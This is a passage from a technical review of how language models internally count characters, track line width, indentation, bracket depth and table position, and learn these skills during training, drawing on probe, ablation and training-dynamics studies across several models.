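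It is also unclear whether the probes detected the character count or the number of characters remaining. Every line had the same width, so the characters remaining were always 150 minus the count, and a probe that could predict one could predict the other equally well. This matters most for Gemma-3-4B, where the best layer is more than halfway through the network, because in Haiku, features for the distance to the end of the line appear about a third of the way through.

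The probes also cannot show that these models count characters and not just tokens. By the rough calculation given earlier for Haiku, a probe could reach an $R^2$ of about 0.94 even if the model tracked only the number of tokens in the line, and all seven open models score below that.

Their line breaking is better evidence. Under the same assumptions, a model that counted only tokens would typically misjudge the length of a full 150-character line by about 14 characters. If it were well calibrated, it would give the newline an average probability of 0.3 to 0.4 where lines end. T-Tech measured 0.575 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.550 for Qwen3-8B, so these two probably take token length into account, unless they give newlines too much probability everywhere. Pythia-410m's average of 0.391 is consistent with either kind of counting. The GPT-2 models averaged between 0.053 and 0.099.

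*Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), an earlier draft from January, adds very little to this. It plots the first six principal components for Llama-3.1-8B. Sinii writes that the results contradict Anthropic's, but the draft's list of differences contains only placeholder text. The differences, in layer and number of components, appear in the February study. Sinii worked on both, so they count as one replication. In an independent check by Todd and colleagues, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B also did best at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150, and three components held 96.8 percent of the variance.

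### Position features and their labels

For Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, T-Tech could also look for sparse features, because other researchers had already published dictionaries for these models. They averaged each feature's activity at every character count and ranked the features by how much this average varied across counts. Many of the top features respond to only part of the line, as in Haiku. One in Llama peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma near 69. Among the top 20 in each model, the peaks cover almost the whole line, though GPT-2's features are less tidy and cluster towards the ends.

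The researchers then projected the average vectors onto the space spanned by the selected features, and the curve hardly changed in Llama and Gemma. This is a looser test than the one on Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from how active each feature was.

Public dictionaries usually come with automated labels, which a language model writes by reading passages in which a feature is active and briefly describing what they have in common. When T-Tech compared the labels with the activity curves, the labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

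A labeller would fail here because the passages that activate the feature at character 62 share a distance from the last newline but may have no words or topics in common. Nobody can see that distance in a short excerpt without counting, so the labeller describes whatever else the passages happen to share. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they browsed Haiku's features by eye. Anyone who searches a dictionary's labels for "position in line" will probably miss most of the relevant features. Running the features on text with known counts, as both groups did, finds them without labels.

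### Training Llama on the shape of its count

Todd and colleagues went further than reading Llama's count. They trained the model to represent it better and checked whether its line breaking improved.

The researchers wrapped FineWeb documents at widths up to 300 characters and measured how far the model's first predicted newline on each line was from the correct position. Because the text already contained the real newlines, a prediction could be early but never late. The measure therefore complements T-Tech's, which detects missed newlines but not early ones.

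They then trained two versions of a small add-on module for layers 0 to 5. Both versions had the same size and trained for 400 steps on the same 1,600 documents, wrapped at widths from 20 to 150. One learned in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token. The other was the helix training mentioned earlier, which gives no feedback on the model's output. Its target for each count was a point on an ideal helix at layer 5:

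$$u_v = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \frac{v}{T}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the character count and $T$ is the number of characters per turn, which was 155. The helix lay in the directions defined by three probes.

| Model | Mean error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| After ordinary training | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| After helix training | 7.3 | 0.93 |

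Surprisingly, helix training worked even though it didn't reward the model for correct line breaks. After five or more earlier lines, the model was within about 0.4 characters of the ordinarily trained version, but it did worse after only one to three. One would expect this if helix training makes the model's count more precise but doesn't teach it to infer a line width from few examples.

Ordinary training reduced the error by two thirds while barely changing the fit to the helix, so Llama can become much better at line breaking without a more regular helix. Part of this gain may have had little to do with counting. Training lowered the rate of early line breaks only from 33.9 to 29.9 percent. The larger change was in how early the breaks came. The original model sometimes predicted a newline 40 to 100 characters or more before the limit, which looks more like mistaking the end of a sentence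 for the end of a paragraph than like miscounting.

Helix training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 65.4 to 62.5 percent, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 52.5 to 49.8 percent. Ordinary training left both scores almost unchanged.

A cleaner helix does not fully explain the improvement. As noted earlier, copying it into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, and copying coordinates from the ordinarily trained version gave the same result. Copying more of the vector helped, especially later in the network. At layers 14 to 20, copying just the 64 directions in which the two models differed most reduced the error to about 9.3. Training towards the helix must therefore have also changed other parts of the vector that later layers rely on.

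### How much the helix itself contributes

The researchers also replaced the helix with other targets, keeping the rest of the training similar. A straight line, as mentioned earlier, did almost as well. The full set of results makes the helix look less special still:

| Target | Directions trained | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal helix | Three probes | 7.3 |
| The count itself, for every token | Count probe | 7.9 |
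| Circle only | Two wave probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, spread out | Three probes | 9.0 |
| The model's own averages, spread out | Top three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training a probe's output to equal the count, without specifying a curve, produced 90 percent of the helix's improvement. The line produced 82 percent. Even a helix in random directions produced nearly half, presumably because any target that is different for each count forces the early layers to compute the count more precisely.

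The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that Llama's count is a noisy version of a perfect helix. The helix-like shape in the plots appears in the top three principal components, and removing those components had badly disrupted line breaking. Yet pulling the averages in that same space onto an ideal helix hardly helped, while spreading out the model's existing curve reduced the error to 9.6, or to 7.8 with a larger spread.

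### Whether PCA produces the curve

A more basic doubt is whether the helix reflects the models or only the use of PCA, which tends to produce waves from any data that change smoothly along a range. If neighbouring counts have similar vectors and distant counts do not, the direction that captures the most variance will usually separate the start of the line from the end. The next separates the middle from both ends, and later ones divide the line more and more finely. Each is roughly a wave, and plotting two or three against each other gives arches, loops and spirals.

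This is a familiar problem in other fields. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes how PCA on small patches of photographs yields waves. These arise because a patch's statistics don't depend on its position in the picture, and they are not evidence of any structure in natural images. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) named the effect "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that very different datasets can yield similar components, and that plots of these components often have shapes that seem meaningful. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, gives two signs of the effect: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance.

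The fitted period of the helix is a good reason to take the objection seriously. T-Tech measured the angle of each average vector in the plane of the first two components and fitted a line to it. One full turn took 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B. These models have different tokenizers and training data, so it would be odd for all three to have learned the same period. But they were all tested on the same text, wrapped at 150 characters, and T-Tech itself notes the match between the period and the line width.

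Todd and colleagues got their period of 155 characters by the same method, also from counts up to 150. When they extended the range to 300, the original model's fit to the helix fell from 0.69 to 0.18, because the curve did not make a second turn. So 155 characters is not a natural cycle in Llama's counting. If the period comes from the range, repeating the fit on text wrapped at 75 characters should give a period of roughly 75.

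We can also work out what a smooth sequence with nothing special about it would look like. Let $t$ run from −1 at the start of the line to 1 at the end. In the simplest case, the first two components are half a wave and a full wave:

$$\left(\sin\frac{\pi t}{2},\ \cos \pi t\right)$$

The curve starts at (−1, −1), climbs to (0, 1) and comes down to (1, −1). It is an arch, but its angle measured from the centre changes by 270 degrees, and T-Tech's method would give it a period of about 170 characters. T-Tech's average turns per character work out to total turns of about 289 degrees for Llama, 283 for Qwen, 271 for GPT-2 and 262 for Gemma. None completes a circle, and all are close to the arch's 270 degrees.

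The match isn't exact. The three stronger models have shorter fitted periods than the arch, and in Llama the component that rises almost steadily comes third, after the two that rotate, when in the simple case it should come first. Still, smoothness alone can explain much of the helix in these plots.

The curve could still be real. Karkada and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue that word embeddings really do vary in waves if the statistics of text depend only on how far apart two months or years are. On this view, the waves come from the data, and a model could have them without needing them for any computation. However, the proofs cover words whose co-occurrences researchers can measure, so they don't cover character counts, which aren't words in the text.

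### Evidence that does not depend on PCA

The sparse features show that the vectors follow a curve, because a feature could not peak at character 62 and then decline if the vectors lay along a straight line. T-Tech found such features in Llama and Gemma by ranking activity, without using PCA. Many curves besides a helix would produce these features, so they don't establish the curve's exact shape.

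The earlier ablation in Llama and substitution of counts in Haiku show that the models use the directions in which the curve lies, but neither result depends much on its shape. If the averages lay on a straight line or in a scattered cloud, removing the directions that hold them would still hurt performance, and swapping one average for another could still change the model's decision.

The best evidence that shape matters comes from the weights of Haiku's boundary heads, which line up the curve for character count with the curve for line width at a small offset. As noted earlier, most strongly bent curves could not be lined up this way. PCA can't have created the alignment, because the heads' matrices come from training, and Gurnee and colleagues measured the similarities before reducing anything to a plot.

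Nobody has published the equivalent test for line breaking in an open model. The closest result is from Dunefsky and colleagues, who found three similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B, but on tasks that involve counting down. The test requires probes for line width, which T-Tech could not have trained on its data because every line had the same width. Todd and colleagues varied the width but trained probes only for the character count. If they added width probes, they could compare the count and width curves through the weights of every head in Llama-3.1-8B.

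## How line counting is learned during training

Language models learn to count characters during training, without being programmed to. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, which measures how improbable each token that actually came next was under the model's predictions. If the model gave that token a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4. In wrapped text, a model that doesn't count has a high loss on newlines, because without a count, almost any word could be the last on its line.

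### What counting is worth in bits

Suppose each word is one token and a typical line has 15 words and a newline, or just under 70 characters. A model that has learned only how common newlines are gives them a probability of 1/16 everywhere. Its loss is 4 bits at the newline, plus 0.09 bits at each of the 15 words because it gave some probability to a newline that didn't come. The total is 5.4 bits per line.

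Newlines add no loss on average for a model that knows the width and counts perfectly, because the words and the width together determine where every newline goes. Such a model is still uncertain about a newline when the next word could be either "of", which would fit on the line, or "through", which would not. But the loss at the newline is recovered on average at the next word, because the newline rules out the words short enough to fit.

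Partial counting helps too. The two middle rows of this table are rough estimates, which use the same assumptions about token lengths as before and treat errors as bell-shaped:

| What the model tracks | Extra cost per line |
|---|---|
| How common newlines are | 5.4 bits |
| Tokens since the last newline | 3.2 bits |
| Characters, with a typical error of 5 | 2.2 bits |
| Characters, exactly | 0 bits |

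Spread over 16 tokens, 5.4 bits is about a third of a bit per token, but the model gains this only in wrapped text. If wrapped text made up 1 percent of the training data, the average gain would be about 0.003 bits per token. The incentive to count therefore depends heavily on how much wrapped text the training data contains, which fits T-Tech's explanation for the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia.

*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015), one of the early studies of line-length neurons, supports the argument. It compared recurrent networks with n-gram models, which see only a fixed number of preceding characters, and traced the recurrent networks' advantage to long-range structure. The recurrent networks read one character at a time, so they could track line length by counting characters and did not have to learn token lengths.

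### A sudden improvement

Line counting improved abruptly in the experiment that followed its development most closely, even though each small improvement in counting lowers the loss. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a 2026 workshop paper, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with one fixed line width. The model suddenly began to place breaks accurately, and at the same time its vectors for different character counts formed a one-dimensional manifold, a curve with the counts in order along it.

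Chaudhari also ablated the character-count subspace at different stages of training. Early on, the ablation had no effect. As the curve formed and approached its final shape, ablation raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a newline.

The timing is good evidence that the model's new skill depends on the curve. It doesn't show whether the count formed before later layers learned to use it or at the same time, because the early ablation would have no effect in either case. The fixed width also makes the task easier than the one Claude 3.5 Haiku faces, because the model can learn the width once instead of inferring it from earlier lines. The experiment therefore addresses how a count forms, but not how boundary heads learn to compare counts with many different widths.

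### Escaping a saddle point

Chaudhari attributes the sudden change to training having been stuck near a *saddle point*. If the loss is the height of a landscape and the weights are the coordinates, a saddle point is like a mountain pass, where the ground is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Training moves downhill, so near a saddle point it moves very slowly until it has drifted far enough in a falling direction.

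A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let its output be $ab$, let the correct output be 1, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. At $a=b=0$, changing only one weight does nothing, because the product stays at zero. Increasing both together lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it, so this is a saddle point. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights change at the rates

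$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab)$$

If both weights start at a small value $\alpha$, they grow roughly as $\alpha e^t$. Growth is proportional to size, so small weights take a long time to have any visible effect:

| Starting value $\alpha$ | Time until the output reaches 0.1 | Further time until it reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

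Smaller starting weights lengthen the delay before improvement begins, but not the time the improvement takes. Attention has the same structure, since the QK and OV circuits are each a product of two weight matrices. A counting head also helps little until later layers use its output, and those layers can't learn to use it until the head produces a useful count.

Chaudhari found two signs of such an escape. First, a direction of negative curvature, along which the loss bends downwards, appeared only temporarily. In the two-weight model, the loss likewise bends downwards along the line $a=b$ at the saddle point, but upwards at the solution. Second, the attention weights changed by low-rank updates, meaning that the matrices changed along only a few directions, as we would expect if only a few directions lead down from the saddle point.

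Each reduction in the scale of the initial weights also slowed the transition. The two-weight model predicts a delay, but the slowdown is weaker evidence for the model than the curvature is, because small initial weights can slow training for other reasons.

Most of the theory concerns linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by matrices. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that training from small weights passes a series of saddle points, and that the network's overall matrix gains rank along the way. They proved this only for the part of training between the first two saddle points. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) reports that, in two-layer linear networks, the time spent near each saddle point grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the initial scale, while the move to the next takes about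 the same time whatever the scale. Transformers are not linear, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have not fully established how these dynamics relate to how attention heads specialise in realistic models.

Barez and colleagues also point out that loss can drop suddenly without a sudden change in any one component, because many heads improving gradually can together produce a sharp transition. This could easily apply to Haiku, which uses eleven heads in its first two layers to build the count. Still, attention is a likely source of the delay. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, a study of small transformers on algorithmic tasks, also found long plateaus followed by abrupt improvement, and identified slowness in learning where to attend as a key bottleneck. The models often learned part of the solution during the plateau. For line breaking, this partial solution might be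 a constant newline probability or a count of tokens.

### Why the representation is a smooth curve

A saddle point can explain when the count appears but not why it forms a smooth curve. Karkada and colleagues trace such curves to the statistics of text. Their proofs cover word-embedding models such as Word2Vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the embeddings depend on a matrix of associations:

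$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The embeddings keep the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. How strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on the gap between them, so January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. Since the months form a ring, their part of $M$ is circulant, like the similarity matrix in the ringing example, and its eigenvectors are waves. The two slowest waves place the months on a circle. Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve.

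The theory also gives the size of each wave. When association decays exponentially with the gap, the variance along a wave that completes $n$ cycles per year is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+(\pi n\sigma)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the decay time in half-years. If association falls by a factor of $e$ every two months, $\sigma$ is 1/3. The twice-yearly wave then has 39 percent of the variance of the yearly one, and the next has 19 percent. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a circle, and further components add ripples.

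To test whether the circle depends on lists of months in the training text, the researchers took a matrix of word associations built from Wikipedia and removed the 144 entries that link months to each other. The embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out "May", which has another meaning.) Other words supply the missing information because the time of year affects many words at once. For example, "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August.

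*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of symmetry, but only for word embeddings. The theorems don't cover character counts, which aren't words and exist only in the vectors that attention computes for each occurrence of a token.

The explanation might still apply by analogy. Like the time of year, position in a line is a hidden variable that affects the text, here by determining when a newline comes. If a document collection has many line widths, moving from 42 to 43 characters changes the chance of a newline in much the same way as moving from 92 to 93, which would be a rough translation symmetry. Karkada and colleagues mention line breaking as a case where a model uses this kind of curve, but they don't derive it.

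Chaudhari's experiment fits the analogy poorly. It used only one line width, so an extra character matters a lot near the end of the line and hardly at all near the start. The symmetry therefore fails, yet an ordered curve still formed. The curve may have formed simply because lines that differ by one character give the counting heads nearly the same inputs, which tends to make the vectors for nearby counts similar whatever the statistics of the text.

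Some evidence suggests that context can bring a model's vectors closer to the predicted shape. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the vectors for the months became more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues say explaining this would need a new theory. Todd and colleagues suggest that the geometry should be most distorted for values that are rare in training. That would fit Llama-3.1-8B's larger errors at long line widths, but long lines also contain more tokens to miscount, so the errors alone don't show that rarity is the cause.

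### When models learn what is inside their tokens

The model must also learn token lengths, but the closest controlled study is about spelling. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 19 text-editing tasks. Seven involved moving, replacing or deleting whole words, and the other twelve required knowledge of letters, as in deleting every "r". The words were random strings, so grammar and English spelling gave no clues.

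The models learned the letter tasks suddenly and late. The table gives the training step at which this happened for vocabularies of four-letter tokens:

| Model size | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | Not within 750,000 steps | Not within 750,000 steps |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected as links are added. Here the links are between tokens and the letters they contain. The theory predicts that the required training grows with $\sqrt{|V|K}$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $K$ is the number of letters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the training time by 1.41. In the table, the training time increases by factors of 1.44 and 1.36.

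The models learned earlier, at between 20,000 and 110,000 steps, when a small extra module gave them direct access to letters. Most of the delay must therefore have come from the models' inability to see the letters within tokens directly, rather than from the difficulty of the editing itself.

These results don't transfer directly to token length, because within each run all the multi-letter tokens were equally long. Token length is probably easier to learn than spelling. Cosma and colleagues argue that spelling takes so long to learn because people rarely mention which letters a word contains. But every full line of wrapped text gives information about token lengths, because they add up to nearly the line width. From enough of these rough equations, a model could work out the length of every common token.

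### Evidence from training checkpoints

Researchers can also follow a skill through *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this for a two-layer transformer with three million parameters and no MLP layers, trained for 50,000 steps on ordinary text. For each token, they measured how small changes to each attention head's weights affected the prediction of that token relative to the model's overall loss. They plotted tokens with similar results close together.

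By step 9,000, a group of spaces that followed other spaces had separated from the rest of the plot. By the end of training, it formed a fin, with longer runs of spaces generally further out. The average measurements for spaces had begun to shift around step 1,000, before those for repeated sequences. Handling repeated sequences is a well-studied skill, and it developed mostly between steps 2,000 and 17,500. Three other training runs gave similar plots overall.

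Wang and colleagues interpret the fin as a structure for counting spaces, though they don't explain how it works. The plot shows that the heads' influence changes with the length of the run, which could happen without the model keeping an explicit count. Counting spaces is also simpler than counting characters in a line, because their tokenizer often makes each space a separate token, so all the tokens in a run can have the same length.

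Models of the same size can learn a skill at very different points in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of several Pythia sizes, with only the random seed differing between runs of the same size. On a task of continuing a repeated series of numbers, larger models succeeded earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. If line breaking varies as much, part of the gap that T-Tech found between Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m could be due to chance.

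The order in which models learn skills seems more stable. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that several families of open models learned copying first, then changing case, then altering word forms, and later translation. Of 76 tasks that combined simpler ones, 54 emerged no earlier than their components. The order was much less consistent between models when the study used relative instead of absolute accuracy thresholds. Line breaking combines token lengths, a running count, a line width and a guess at the next word, so it should emerge after at least some of these. Researchers could easily check this by running a newline test and a probe for each component on each of Pythia's public checkpoints.

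## Indentation, nesting and table position

Code and tables depend on other running quantities besides the character count. Most have a much smaller range, but a model also has to work them out from earlier tokens.

**Indentation level.** In Python, the spaces at the start of a line show which block of code the line belongs to. Many tokenizers have single tokens for runs of spaces, so one token can often indicate the indentation level. The model must then retain this information until the end of the line, because the next line usually starts at the same level, one level deeper (after a colon), or one or more levels shallower (when a block ends).

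**Bracket depth** is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives the example ([{}]), where the depth after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Because attention averages, a head that attended equally to all $t$ tokens so far, copying +1 from openers and −1 from closers, would output the depth divided by $t$. A depth of 2 would give 0.5 after four tokens but 0.05 after forty.

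**Table position.** In Markdown, a common plain-text format, vertical bars separate a table's cells and each row has its own line. A cell's column is the number of bars since the last newline, so this count restarts on every line, as the character count does. The cell's row is the number of newlines since the top of the table.

### Row and column features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues used 20 synthetic Markdown tables to look for table features in Haiku. They found two families of features on the separator tokens, one that responds to particular rows and another that responds to particular columns. A model needs both the row and the column to predict a cell, since the column may determine whether the cell should contain a word or a number.

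They then trained probes for the row and column index on larger tables. The similarities between the probes show ringing, and in three principal components the probes trace the baseball-seam curve described earlier. This resembles the character count, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers neither changed these representations nor traced the heads that compute them. The earlier caution about PCA also applies. Later columns are further along the line, so a column feature could partly reflect the character count unless cell widths vary enough to separate the two.

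### Probes in three open models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took these measurements to Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They used 2,000 synthetic Markdown tables, 3,000 Python samples from The Stack (a public collection of source code) and 3,000 bracket samples, half synthetic and half from The Stack. At each layer they trained probes on 4,000 tokens and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the best test accuracy, with the layer in brackets:

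| Quantity | Range | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 98.3% (12) | 99.6% (24) | 99.2% (16) |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 94.3% (12) | 94.7% (18) | 94.4% (24) |
| Table row | 0–14 | 74.6% (16) | 82.1% (22) | 80.3% (22) |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53.8% (2) | 52.5% (6) | 57.3% (2) |

The bracket probes scored at least 99 percent on their training tokens, so they had largely memorised them.

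The indentation scores may overstate the models' ability, because deeply indented code is rare. A probe that did well on shallow code and badly on deep code could still score 94 percent. Jiang had the same problem when counting brackets in Python functions. Only 7 of 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 chunks of code, and ordinary accuracy differed by up to 55 points from balanced accuracy, which gives every value equal weight.

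### Why indentation takes more than one dimension

Bassi and Tomar also averaged the vectors for each value and ran PCA on the averages. From the middle layers on, a single component explains more than 90 percent of the variance for table columns and bracket depth. For indentation, the first component explains only 47 to 54 percent, and it takes two or three components to reach 90 percent.

A gentle bend in the curve wouldn't explain this, because the first component would still hold 79 percent if the six levels were evenly spaced around half a circle. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the level interacts with the structure of the code, which seems likely. Lines at level 0 are often imports and function definitions, lines at level 1 are often the bodies of functions, and deeper lines tend to sit inside loops and conditions. The average vector for a level therefore reflects what its lines usually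 do as well as how far they are indented, and these differences may point in different directions. Placing the same statements at every level would show how many dimensions belong to indentation itself.

Qwen3-4B is an exception. In its middle layers, the first component's share jumps to nearly 100 percent for both indentation and table rows. This could mean that the model arranges the levels along a straight line, but a single outlying average would have the same effect. In many language models the vector at the first token is far longer than any other, and because a file or table normally begins at level 0 or row 0, that vector could distort the average there. Repeating the analysis without first tokens would show whether they cause the jump.

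### Twist, alignment and ordinality

To find heads that transform these curves, Bassi and Tomar multiplied the average vector $\bar h_v$ for each value $v$ by a head's query matrix, $\bar q_v = W_Q \bar h_v$, and computed three scores:

| Score | Definition | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Twist | 1 minus the correlation between the pairwise distances among the $\bar h_v$ and those among the $\bar q_v$ | The head rearranges the distances between values |
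| Alignment | Share of the variance of the $\bar q_v$ in their first principal component | The values fall along one line |
| Ordinality | Size of the rank correlation between $v$ and position along that component | The values keep their order |

The highest twist for indentation is 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. For bracket depth, no head in any of the three models exceeds 0.13.

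A pure rotation would have a twist score of 0 because it leaves every distance unchanged. Despite its name, then, the score doesn't measure the rotation that boundary heads perform in Haiku. It also uses only the query half of the head, so it can't show that the head compares two quantities.

Bassi and Tomar report that Qwen3-4B's high-twist heads for indentation preserve the order of the levels, with ordinality of at least 0.77. With only six levels, a score that high can easily arise by chance. About one random order in ten scores at least 0.77, and the order 0, 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 is enough to reach it. Their comparison with numeric magnitude, roughly the number of digits in a number, is more informative. The ordinality of the high-twist heads there was at most 0.23.

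### Whether the token itself gives the value

Bassi and Tomar explain their results by saying that a clean one-dimensional curve forms when the model can read the value from the token itself, as they say it can for bracket depth and table column. Heads then only have to read the curve. Table rows and indentation require information from other positions, so heads have to build the representation, and the result is messier.

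An opening parenthesis is the same token at nesting depth 1 and at depth 7, and a vertical bar is the same token after every table column. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 don't add position vectors to their embeddings, so each token's starting vector is the same at every depth or column. Indentation is more local than nesting depth or table position, since a single whitespace token can represent the whole indent.

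The probe results are also evidence against the explanation. If the column could be read from the token, the probes should do best at the very start of the network, but they peak at layers 12, 24 and 16. Bracket depth should be among the easiest quantities to read, but it has the lowest scores.

The clean curve for brackets may only reflect a difference between depth 0 and deeper nesting. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 8, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, while depth 0 points in a different direction. One outlier and a tight cluster are enough to put almost all the variance in one component, regardless of the order within the cluster. The token helps identify depth 0, because in a string made only of brackets, depth can return to 0 only at a closing bracket. The synthetic strings strengthened this clue because they always closed with a round bracket, whichever kind had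 been opened. One sparse feature in the same layer rises steadily with depth and another peaks at the maximum, which is some evidence that the model also distinguishes between deeper levels.

The amount of adding each task requires may predict the scores better. Indentation requires only copying. A column index requires counting at most eight bars on the same line, a row index requires counting up to 14 newlines spread over the whole table, and depth requires a sum in which later tokens cancel earlier ones. This is only a guess, because the tasks differ so much in their ranges and data.

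Bassi and Tomar's patching experiment doesn't settle the question. They replaced each vector's coordinates in the top three directions with those from a token with a different value. Probe accuracy fell by 26 to 83 points for the four layout quantities, but by no more than one point when they used random directions instead. However, the averages differ most along the top three directions, so replacing those coordinates was bound to reduce the accuracy of a probe trained to tell the values apart. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that they didn't measure the effect on what the models wrote afterwards.

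It also does not show that a probe could find the value only in those directions. Jiang removed a probe's direction from small models and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case, even after Jiang had removed all the directions that the old probe used.

### Closing a bracket without knowing the depth

To close brackets correctly, a model needs the most recent unclosed opening bracket, which attention can fetch directly. It doesn't have to use depth as a number, and depth alone wouldn't be enough, because "([" and "[(" both have a depth of 2 but need different closing brackets next.

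Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with at least 20 types of bracket. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head put 98 percent or more of its attention on the matching opener. On the harder versions of the task, blocking this connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection. A probe could read nesting depth from the same models (correlation 0.67), but removing the depth directions made no difference.

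That last result is weak evidence that the models don't use depth, by Jiang's argument, since the information may have survived elsewhere in the vector. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe beat chance, representations that had looked unimportant turned out to account for most of the task performance. A head could also use depth less visibly, to find the matching opener, which is the most recent one with the same depth as the current position. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this, because changing the depth and distance directions inside the head's queries and keys affected where it attended.

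The end of a Python block poses a similar problem. A model could track the indentation level as a number, or it could attend to the line that opened the block and copy its whitespace. A probe could decode indentation accurately in either case, so its accuracy doesn't show which method the model uses.

### Removing the whitespace from code

Language models seem able to follow the structure of code without indentation. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ten models fill in missing sections of programs after deleting all the indentation, newlines and spaces that Java, C++ and C# don't require. They then ran the completed programs against test cases. No model's pass rate fell by more than 4.2 points, and none of the falls was statistically significant. GPT-4o's pass rate, for example, rose from 63.1 to 65.6 percent in Java and fell from 63.7 to 61.8 percent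 in C++.

These languages mark blocks with curly brackets, so their indentation only repeats the information in bracket depth. The experiment shows that models can rely on the brackets alone. It provides little evidence about Python, where indentation is part of the grammar and the researchers could remove only optional spaces.

The models wrote formatted code even when the surrounding code had no formatting. They can't have copied the indentation of their first indented lines from that code, so they must have worked out the indentation level from the code's structure. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lower in Java with only the newlines removed (62.8 percent) than with all formatting removed (67.9 percent), perhaps because half-formatted code is rare in training data.

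Correct indentation seems to come early in training. The developers of K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model, reviewed a sample of its Python answers by hand. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that all of them were correctly indented from the earliest checkpoint tested, including answers that were otherwise wrong.

Later training can also badly damage a model's ability to indent code. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes training a student model to match the predictions of a teacher with a different tokenizer. Where the text was all whitespace, the teacher's probabilities partly reflected how its tokenizer divides up spaces. If one tokenizer writes eight spaces as a single token and another as two tokens of four, for instance, a high probability for the four-space token doesn't mean the line should be indented by four. Training the student to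 match these probabilities raised errors in block indentation to 84 percent and cut the pass rate from 49 to 9 percent, although the code was still valid Python and the student's mathematics didn't suffer. Leaving out the whitespace positions, about 3.5 percent of the code data, prevented the collapse.

### Alignment and order in plain-text tables

Alignment carries information in many forms and tables that have no bars between cells. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of 1,777 US government forms in two versions, one as a plain run of text and one with spaces added to keep the original columns. Alignment raised the share of fields extracted correctly from 91.8 to 95.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 89.3 to 94.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, both text-only models. The smallest model with results for both versions, InternVL3.5 1B, gained 18 percentage points.

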